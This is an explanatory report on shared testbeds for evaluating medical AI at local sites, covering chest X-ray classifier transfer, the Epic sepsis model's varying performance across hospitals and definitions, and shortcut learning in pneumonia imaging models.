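# Shared testbeds for evaluating AI in local deployment conditions

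## What a central test can miss at the place of use

A shared testbed for AI is a common set of tasks, software and rules that many organisations use to test the same models on their own data or in their own work. Developers normally test a model before release, but hospitals, banks and offices then run it on cases and equipment that the developer never saw, and its performance may change. A shared testbed lets organisations measure that change at many places and compare the results. Most of the evidence on the subject comes from medicine, where researchers often re-test a model at hospitals other than the one that supplied its data.

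A classifier can miss many more cases at a new hospital than at the one that supplied its training images. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained an image classifier on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in the United States, then ran it on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The classifier scores every image for each of 14 findings and flags a finding when its score passes a cut-off, which the researchers had set using NIH images. On NIH test images, it separated X-rays with and without a finding well. It flagged oedema (fluid in the lungs) in only 42% of the NIH X-rays that showed it, and in 0.8% of those from Stanford, or one out of 121. A second classifier, of a different design, flagged none of the Stanford X-rays that showed oedema.

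Yet the first classifier still ranked the Stanford images well. Given one X-ray with oedema and one without, it assigned the higher score to the one with oedema more than 82% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the ranking would have concluded that the model had transferred without problems.

### Kinds of test

A site is a place where a model is used, with its own data, equipment and routines. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model into use there, and the developer is the organisation that built it. Central evaluation is testing by the developer or a single outside body, usually before release, on test material that the tester holds. External validation is testing a model on data from a site or period not used to build it. Local validation is testing at the site that will use the model, to guide decisions about its use there.

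The Stanford test was an external validation. It would have been a local validation if Stanford had run it to decide whether to turn on the classifier, even with the same images and calculations.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that no number of external validations can remove all doubt about how a model will perform at a new hospital, even with good results from tens of varied locations, so they recommend validating it locally before use. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that, of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, only 61% check accuracy on their own patients and 44% check for bias. Better-resourced hospitals check more often than rural ones and those in deprived areas.

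### What the scores measure

Most of the medical models in question give each patient or image a score, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert or some other action. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags at that threshold. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but usually lowers specificity.

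AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Medical statisticians also call it the c-statistic. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on any one threshold. If every score at a new hospital were lower by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but patients who had been just above the threshold would fall below it. The oedema result has this pattern, since the scores at Stanford still put patients in largely the right order but the original threshold no longer worked.

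Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what then happens. Of every hundred patients given a 10% risk, about ten should have the event. Calibration too can fail while the AUROC holds steady. Van Calster and colleagues describe how this happened with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, in operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died, against a predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died, against a predicted 7.6%. The model's AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 over the period, with no steady decline.

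Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. For the clinician who receives the alerts it may be the figure that matters most, and it depends on how common the condition is (its prevalence) as well as on the model:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Take a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

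| | Hospital where 10% of cases are positive | Hospital where 2% of cases are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of positives) | 80 | 16 |
| Negative cases | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of negatives) | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170, about 47% | 16 of 114, about 14% |

The same model can produce a much larger share of false alerts where the condition it detects is rarer. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a product that detects unsuspected blood clots in the lungs and has both European and US clearance. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity 95%. Studies for regulatory approval commonly use a sample in which about half the cases are positive, and in such a sample about 5% of the product's alerts would be false. At a hospital where 3% of scans show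 such a clot, 63% of its alerts are false.

If a tool's sensitivity and specificity carry over to a new hospital, the hospital can calculate the positive predictive value from how common the condition is among its own patients, without a testbed. How far they carry over has to be measured, and one recent study allows a rough check. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran one product at its factory threshold in three Turkish hospitals and one Bulgarian hospital. Lung nodules or masses were present in 4% to 19% of examinations, depending on the hospital, and the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 69%. With sensitivity and specificity held at their pooled values of 77% and 89%, prevalence alone would have produced a range of about 23% to 62%, so it could account for most of the spread. The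 rest may be a real difference between the hospitals or may be noise, since one of them contributed only eight positive cases. Basar and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

### How sites differ

Sites differ in **who the cases are**, and prevalence is one part of that difference. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The mix of patients also affects the AUROC, because a model has more trouble ranking people who resemble one another. Across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to build them and 0.64 on outside data. About a third of that drop came from the outside patients being more alike, rather than from a defect in the models.

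Sites also differ in **how they measure the cases**. A hospital in Sichuan built a model that predicts from a bacterial sample's mass spectrum whether the bacterium resists carbapenems, a class of antibiotics. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability*) report an AUROC of 0.83 on the hospital's own later samples, but 0.45 to 0.54, no better than guessing, on samples measured with three other makes of instrument. They do not attribute the whole drop to the instruments, because the outside samples also came from other bacterial populations and some were labelled using a different definition of resistance.

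Sites can also differ in **what counts as the right answer**. In another example from Van Calster and colleagues, seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on 52 of them. A hospital whose radiologists diagnose pneumonia more readily will record more misses for the same model on the same images. The review *AI Predictive Models for Discharge Disposition* notes that studies of models predicting whether a patient goes home after a knee replacement also define the outcome differently, with some counting hospice care as a "nonhome" discharge and others not. A model can therefore score lower at a new site because the site labels or defines the outcome differently.

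The last difference is in **what people do with the output**. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on ten written medical scenarios. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the models to work through the same scenarios did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group without the models. The trial had 1,298 participants and used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all well behind current models, so the size of the gap may have changed. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the gap, a finding that is more durable than its exact size.

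Trained staff can also leave good advice unused. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave its clinicians a language-model assistant that they opened with a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that an audit of 100 cases rated 85 of the responses four or five out of five and none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the audit notes recorded many cases in which nobody acted on correct advice. Penda rebuilt the assistant to run in the background and interrupt only for serious concerns. Clinicians who had the new version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, and the effect grew once the clinics began actively promoting its use. Several of the authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the underlying model. Even so, the result matters for testbed design,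 because running the first assistant on stored records, at any number of clinics, would have produced an excellent score without showing that clinicians often left its advice unused.

Distribution shift is the general term for a gap between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) divides it into population, prevalence, manifestation, acquisition and annotation shift. Manifestation is how a disease shows itself in the body, acquisition covers scanners and protocols, and annotation covers labelling. None of the five covers what people do with the output. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one shift can be useless against another. Corrections that work for differences between scanners fail when the real change is in prevalence, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment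 of medical imaging AI* (2024).

### Who has to trust whom

The most direct way to test a model on data from many sites is to gather the data into one pooled test set. Each site must then trust the holder to keep its records safe and use them only as agreed. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, explain why hospitals hesitate to do this. Hospitals face liability if someone steals or misuses the data, privacy law restricts what they may share, and patients may object. A hospital also pays to clean and format the records, while most of any profit may go to the developer. The developer must also trust the holder with a copy of the model, unless the holder trusts the developer with the data and lets it run the test itself.

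In federated evaluation, each site runs the model on its own data and returns only the results. MedPerf is an open platform for doing this, and organisers of a brain tumour competition have used it across 32 sites. The test can run with no network connection, which limits what a badly written or malicious model could send out. However, the developer must trust every site not to copy the model. A developer that refuses can offer access over the internet instead. Karargyris and colleagues foresee this for models such as GPT-4, through cloud services that guarantee compliance with privacy law, but the hospital must then send out patient data and trust an outside company with them.

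A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The site sends in its data and the developer sends in the model, both encrypted, and only the agreed scores come out. The site doesn't have to trust the developer with its data, nor the developer the site with its model, but both have to trust the maker of the chip, which supplies the proof of what code is running inside (attestation). They also have to trust whoever checked that code, since it could copy patient records into its results.

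When the data are kept private, whether at the hospital or inside the sealed environment, everyone else has to trust that the site chose and labelled its cases properly. With a pooled set, an outsider can open an image and dispute its label.

### Four questions for each case

A bad result at one hospital is weak evidence for shared testbeds on its own. Four questions help to establish what a case adds:

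1. Had a central evaluation given a good result?
2. Did local testing give a materially worse one?
3. Would a more varied central test have shown it?
4. Did anyone change a decision because of it?

A central test has missed a problem only if its own result was good and the local result is materially worse, meaning that the gap is large enough to matter in use and too large to be due to chance. Epic, a US maker of hospital record software, reported an AUROC of 0.77 for its model of missed appointments. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled two outside studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.61, with an upper confidence limit of 0.68, which is a material drop. Small samples seldom allow such a conclusion. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a sample should include at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer category,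 such as patients with the disease.

It is harder to tell whether a better central test would have found the same failure, because a poor outside result can come from a flawed model or from a sound one applied to patients it was never meant for. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) propose a way to distinguish these cases in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*. They train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the records used to develop the model. If it reconstructs a new patient's record badly, that patient is unlike the original patients. The evaluator then scores the model separately on familiar and unfamiliar patients. On Dutch heart-valve data, some models that performed poorly overall matched their original test results in certain subgroups, and some with acceptable overall results had serious weaknesses in others. If the failures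 are among unfamiliar patients, a central test set that included such patients could have revealed them. Failures caused by one hospital's labelling habits, or by staff who ignore alerts, are much harder to reproduce centrally.

The oedema classifier meets the first two conditions, if its ranking at NIH counts as the good central result. It does not meet the third, because a team in Singapore found the fault using images that Stanford had made available for research, and any developer could have done the same before release. Such a test cannot supply the right threshold for the next hospital, which has to come from that hospital's own X-rays. There were no decisions for the finding to change, because the classifier was a research model that no hospital was using.

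## The Epic sepsis model, tested hospital by hospital

Besides its model of missed appointments, Epic supplies hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment improves survival, so a reliable early warning would be valuable. Researchers have tested two versions of the model at more than two dozen US hospitals. There are now enough results to ask how much of a poor local score is due to the hospital, and how much to the model itself or the way the researchers counted.

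Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each item from the patient's record by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Epic built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites.

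### Version 1 at Michigan

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of version 1 of the model at their own hospital. They took the scores the model had produced during 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019, and kept only those from before a patient met the study's definition of sepsis. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

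The hospital set its alert threshold at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. At that threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Most of the patients whose sepsis the model caught had received timely antibiotics anyway. The remaining 183 had not, which is one for every 38 stays with an alert.

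Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false alerts. The model was already missing two thirds of sepsis cases, and a higher threshold would have made it miss more without changing the AUROC.

Singh traced the gap to the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, although billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In Singh's view, Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, and clinicians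 miss some cases. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

### Alerts that follow the doctor

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score rises at 10:15, after the orders enter the record. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The model appears to have given 45 minutes' warning, but the higher score gave the doctor no new information because it resulted from the doctor's own orders.

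Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They studied 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, and noted when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then scored the model on the same stays with three different cut-off times.

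| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks excellent under the most generous evaluation and no better than guessing under the strictest. Any model would show some of the last drop, because an earlier cut-off leaves less of the record to work with. To see how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference suggests that Epic's model had relied on signs that a clinician was already treating the patient.

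### Nine hospitals and a pooled average

Version 1 might have done better outside Michigan's hospital, which is a large referral centre. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals between 2020 and 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses or cancer. This may be because sepsis is hard to tell from the other problems of very sick patients.

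*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists the nine results separately. At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. At the other seven, where the rate was 4% to 8%, they ranged from 0.60 to 0.72 with no clear relation to the rate. The link between AUROC and sepsis rates therefore depends mostly on two hospitals, and nine hospitals are too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from that of cancer or multiple illness.

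The meta-analysis, published in March 2026, covers 22 studies of Epic's tools at 34 sites, with more than 2.3 million patients. Its pooled AUROC for the sepsis model is 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), but this comes from only three studies, the nine-hospital one and the two from Michigan. The Michigan study periods overlap, so some stays probably count twice. Almost none of the variation between the three results is due to chance, so the average is a poor guide to how well the model will work at another hospital.

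Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, performed nearly as well as the company reported, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 compared with Epic's figure of 0.80. The gap was much larger for its end-of-life index, which had a pooled AUROC of 0.76 compared with Epic's 0.89.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to local data. That is a fair description of the evidence, but by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had moved to version 2.

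All eleven sepsis results in the meta-analysis fall below 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. If local conditions were the whole explanation, at least a few hospitals would probably match Epic's three. A shared cause is more likely, and the change of definition is the obvious candidate. In one further study, which defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because it is a single study of different patients.

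### What version 2 changed

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. The new version replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Epic also replaced the billing-code definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with worsening organ function. In the studies of version 2, a patient counts as having a suspected infection when clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics.

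This removes the differences in billing, but the definition still depends on what clinicians do. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated is counted as not having it. A hospital that takes more cultures may record more cases, even if its patients are no sicker.

The other change is local training. Epic sets the model's design and list of inputs, and each hospital matches the inputs to its own records and refits the model on its past patients. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, refit the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Two hospitals with "version 2" therefore have slightly different models, and comparing them tests both Epic's method and how well each hospital carried it out.

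### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had switched to a locally trained version 2 of the Epic model. The study was structured as a small shared testbed, in which each system analysed its own patients using the same definition of sepsis and no patient data moved between systems.

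The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare alerts fairly, Wong and colleagues set each system's threshold to the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic | One academic | Six, academic and community | One safety-net |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
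| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with an alert (calculated) | about 19% | about 15% | about 8% | about 5% |
| Alerts for each case arising within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The positive predictive value counts each encounter once, whereas the row on alerts within 12 hours counts every score above the threshold, so a patient whose score stays high is counted many times. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced the number of alerts at every site, but most of the rest were false.

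The thresholds differ more than the AUROCs do. Emory reaches its target sensitivity with a cut-off of 37, but Michigan needs a cut-off of 14 and would catch fewer cases at 37. Local training did not put the scores on a common scale, so each hospital still has to find its own threshold.

The last row of the table depends partly on how soon each hospital has blood counts available. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because those scores were unreliable. They also left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If the model caught 60% of the rest, it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there. A faster laboratory would raise the 42% without any change to the model.

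Michigan's AUROCs of 0.63 in 2021 and 0.82 in the later study are not directly comparable, because the earlier study covered admitted patients while the later one also included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Most of those people are easy to recognise as free of sepsis, which raises the AUROC. It is fairer to compare version 2 with version 1 on the same encounters, which is possible because version 1 was still running in the background. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold.

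Version 2 also depended less on alerts that came after the doctor had already acted. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off time back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Under a similar rule at Michigan, version 1 had fallen to the level of guessing. However, version 2 was already sending alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to take a culture and give antibiotics, which helps the patient meet the definition of sepsis and makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

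### How much local training explains

Wong and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement came from local training, because all four systems used it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison by testing version 2 without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital network in the Boston area. Its patient-level AUROC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the locally trained models.

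Even without local training, version 2 therefore does not lose most of its accuracy at a new hospital, and much of the gain over version 1 may come from the new design and definition. But the Tufts study had different patients, a simpler measure of organ failure and a different time window, so local training might still have raised the model's AUROC there by several points. To find out, a hospital would have to run version 2 silently on the same patients with and without local training, which none of these studies did.

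### When only the yardstick differs

At Mass General Brigham, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters without showing the scores to clinicians. They then evaluated the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is common in research. Medicare uses SEP-1, which is based on general signs of inflammation together with organ failure, for hospital quality reporting. The CDC uses the Adult Sepsis Event, which requires a sustained course of antibiotics, to track sepsis across the population.

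| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The choice of sepsis definition moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of the four health systems. Two hospitals with identical patients and models could therefore report 0.94 and 0.85 if they used different definitions. Part of the reason may be that the definitions date the onset of sepsis differently. The CDC definition puts it at a median of 1.7 hours after arrival, compared with 5.8 hours for Medicare's SEP-1, so the model has less of the record to work with under the CDC definition. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, but a larger share of alerts was correct under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients met that definition.

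The choice of which encounters to include matters as much. About two thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended without admission to the same hospital. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 over all encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The AUROC varied little across the group's academic, community and small rural hospitals, from 0.88 to 0.90.

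The AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours also varied by hospital unit, from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* describes a related pattern at another institution, where 95% of the clinical variables examined had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so the two percentages may exaggerate the contrast.

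These results help explain why AUROCs differed among the four health systems. Emory and MetroHealth, which had the higher AUROCs, were the two where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Half of MetroHealth's encounters lasted about five hours or less. Its AUROC of 0.92 may reflect how many of its patients came in briefly with minor problems more than how well the model works for those who stay.

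Tuttle and colleagues instead compared results counted by patient with results counted by hour. The usual method gives each patient one score, the highest before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the stay. At Tufts, this method produced the AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every correct one. They then treated each hour of a stay as a separate test of whether the highest score of the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and false alerts rose to 24 for every correct one.

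Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. It discards false alerts that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Short stays also improve the results, because patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, and had little time to set off a false alert. When the researchers simulated a common hospital practice, muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Under this practice, an early false alert could mute a later correct one.

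"Per prediction" can also refer to more than one method. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within 4 or 12 hours, far above the 0.62 at Tufts. The lack of local training at Tufts may partly explain the difference. Another reason may be that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission before averaging. This removes any increase in AUROC that comes from high scores and sepsis both being more common early in a stay.

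A shared testbed for sepsis models would thus need to fix the definition of sepsis, which patients to include, the cut-off time and the unit of counting before anyone compared two hospitals. Software can enforce all four, but if the definition depends on cultures, the results will still reflect differences in how often hospitals take them.

### A model that held up elsewhere

Duke University Hospital built its own deep-learning model, Sepsis Watch, and began using it in its emergency department. The model updates its risk scores every hour. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe this work in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* and acknowledge that it did not show how the model would perform at other hospitals or outside the emergency department.

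Valan and colleagues later tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites, well above any result for version 1 of Epic's model in the meta-analysis.

The setting probably accounts for some of the gap. Valan and colleagues looked only at emergency departments and at the first 36 hours of each encounter, where sepsis is easiest to predict. Version 1 of Epic's model also did better in an emergency department. A study that Dutta and colleagues cite found that, at a safety-net hospital, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.77 under Sepsis-3 and version 2 had 0.90. Version 2 therefore comes close to Sepsis Watch's result at its weakest Summa site, while version 1 remains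 far behind. The comparison is loose because the patients and definitions differ, but it suggests that testing on harder patients does not fully explain version 1's poor results.

Sepsis Watch shows that a model from one hospital can keep its ranking ability at several others, but not whether the model would do as well on the wards or how many false alerts staff would receive.

### The four questions applied to sepsis

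Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1, but local testing gave materially worse results. The studies were large enough to rule out chance, and no hospital in the meta-analysis reached Epic's range. The gap is partly due to how sepsis was defined, though. With Sepsis-3 as the standard, and on the four health systems' more recent and easier mix of patients, version 1 reached 0.84 at its best site. Version 2 did not have this problem. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for it, and some of the four systems' results were below that range and some above.

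A better central test would have revealed most of what was wrong with version 1. Epic could have discarded scores from after treatment began, since the records it already held included the order times. It could have replaced billing codes with a clinical definition, as it later did. Adding a few hospitals with many cancer patients to its three test sites would probably have exposed the model's weakness at such hospitals. Outside researchers found these faults first because they could test the model running in their own hospitals, and no one else had published such a test. This supports independent testing, but only partly supports testing at many sites.

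Each hospital needed its own threshold, even after local training. The share of patients with no usable score depended on how fast the hospital could complete a blood count, and the number of alerts depended on its mix of patients. Epic could have warned customers to expect such differences, but it could not have calculated the figures for a hospital without that hospital's records.

The Michigan study's effect on decisions is harder to establish. Epic rebuilt the model in ways that addressed the published criticisms, and the four health systems in the 2026 study replaced version 1 with the new version. No source shows that the Michigan study caused either step, and many organisations were still using version 1 four years later, which suggests that the study's influence had limits.

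A disappointing AUROC is also not enough to decide whether a hospital should turn a model off. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports on two children's emergency departments where another sepsis model did worse than its vendor had claimed. After the departments adapted the model to their routines, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. Deaths also fell, but the drop could be due to chance, and the before-and-after design can't show whether the model caused the faster treatment. Another before-and-after study, of version 1 of Epic's model, found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues distrust that result because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and the alerts may have led staff to record milder cases.

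## Imaging models that depend on the hospital and its scanner

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model scored well partly because its inputs included the doctors' own orders. An imaging model can also score well by using traces that a hospital or its equipment leaves in the picture. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model learns to depend on a feature that accompanies the diagnosis in its training images but is not a sign of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the examples of pen marks beside skin lesions and the drains used to treat a collapsed lung.

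### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed was the first test of whether neural networks for radiology keep their accuracy at other hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on images not used in training. The table gives the AUROCs.

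| Trained on | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both sets mixed | Indiana test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals scores 0.931 on the mixed test set, by far the best result. But it scores only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, so within each hospital it does no better than a network trained on that hospital's images. Its advantage appears only when the test compares images from different hospitals.

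Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH, so a network that can identify an image's source can score well by rating every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia.

Suppose a model ignores the lungs and scores X-rays only by hospital, giving every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the two hospitals' X-rays with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without it. If one image with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random, there is a 73% chance (0.91 × 0.80) that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 25% of draws, both images come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model on their test images.

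The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right were a strong clue, but they weren't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

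The gap in pneumonia rates came from differences between the sites in both patients and labels. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled its reports also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

To check that the difference in rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built five artificial training groups. Each group had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

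| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new images from the two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on familiar hospitals. With each of the four unequal groups, it did better on familiar hospitals than it had with equal rates, but lost accuracy in Indiana. The Indiana data had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance, but the drop from the third column to the last was statistically significant for all four unequal groups.

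The original network's fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana thus reflects a problem with the first figure more than with the second. The network did at least as well in Indiana as at either of the hospitals whose data trained it. The central test was misleading because it combined two hospitals with very different rates of disease into a single score.

Shortcuts also exist inside a single hospital. A network distinguished portable scans taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images manually. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). If Mount Sinai had validated a model on its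 own images, the model would have scored higher by recognizing the patient's department, which the doctor already knows.

### COVID-19 and the source of the images

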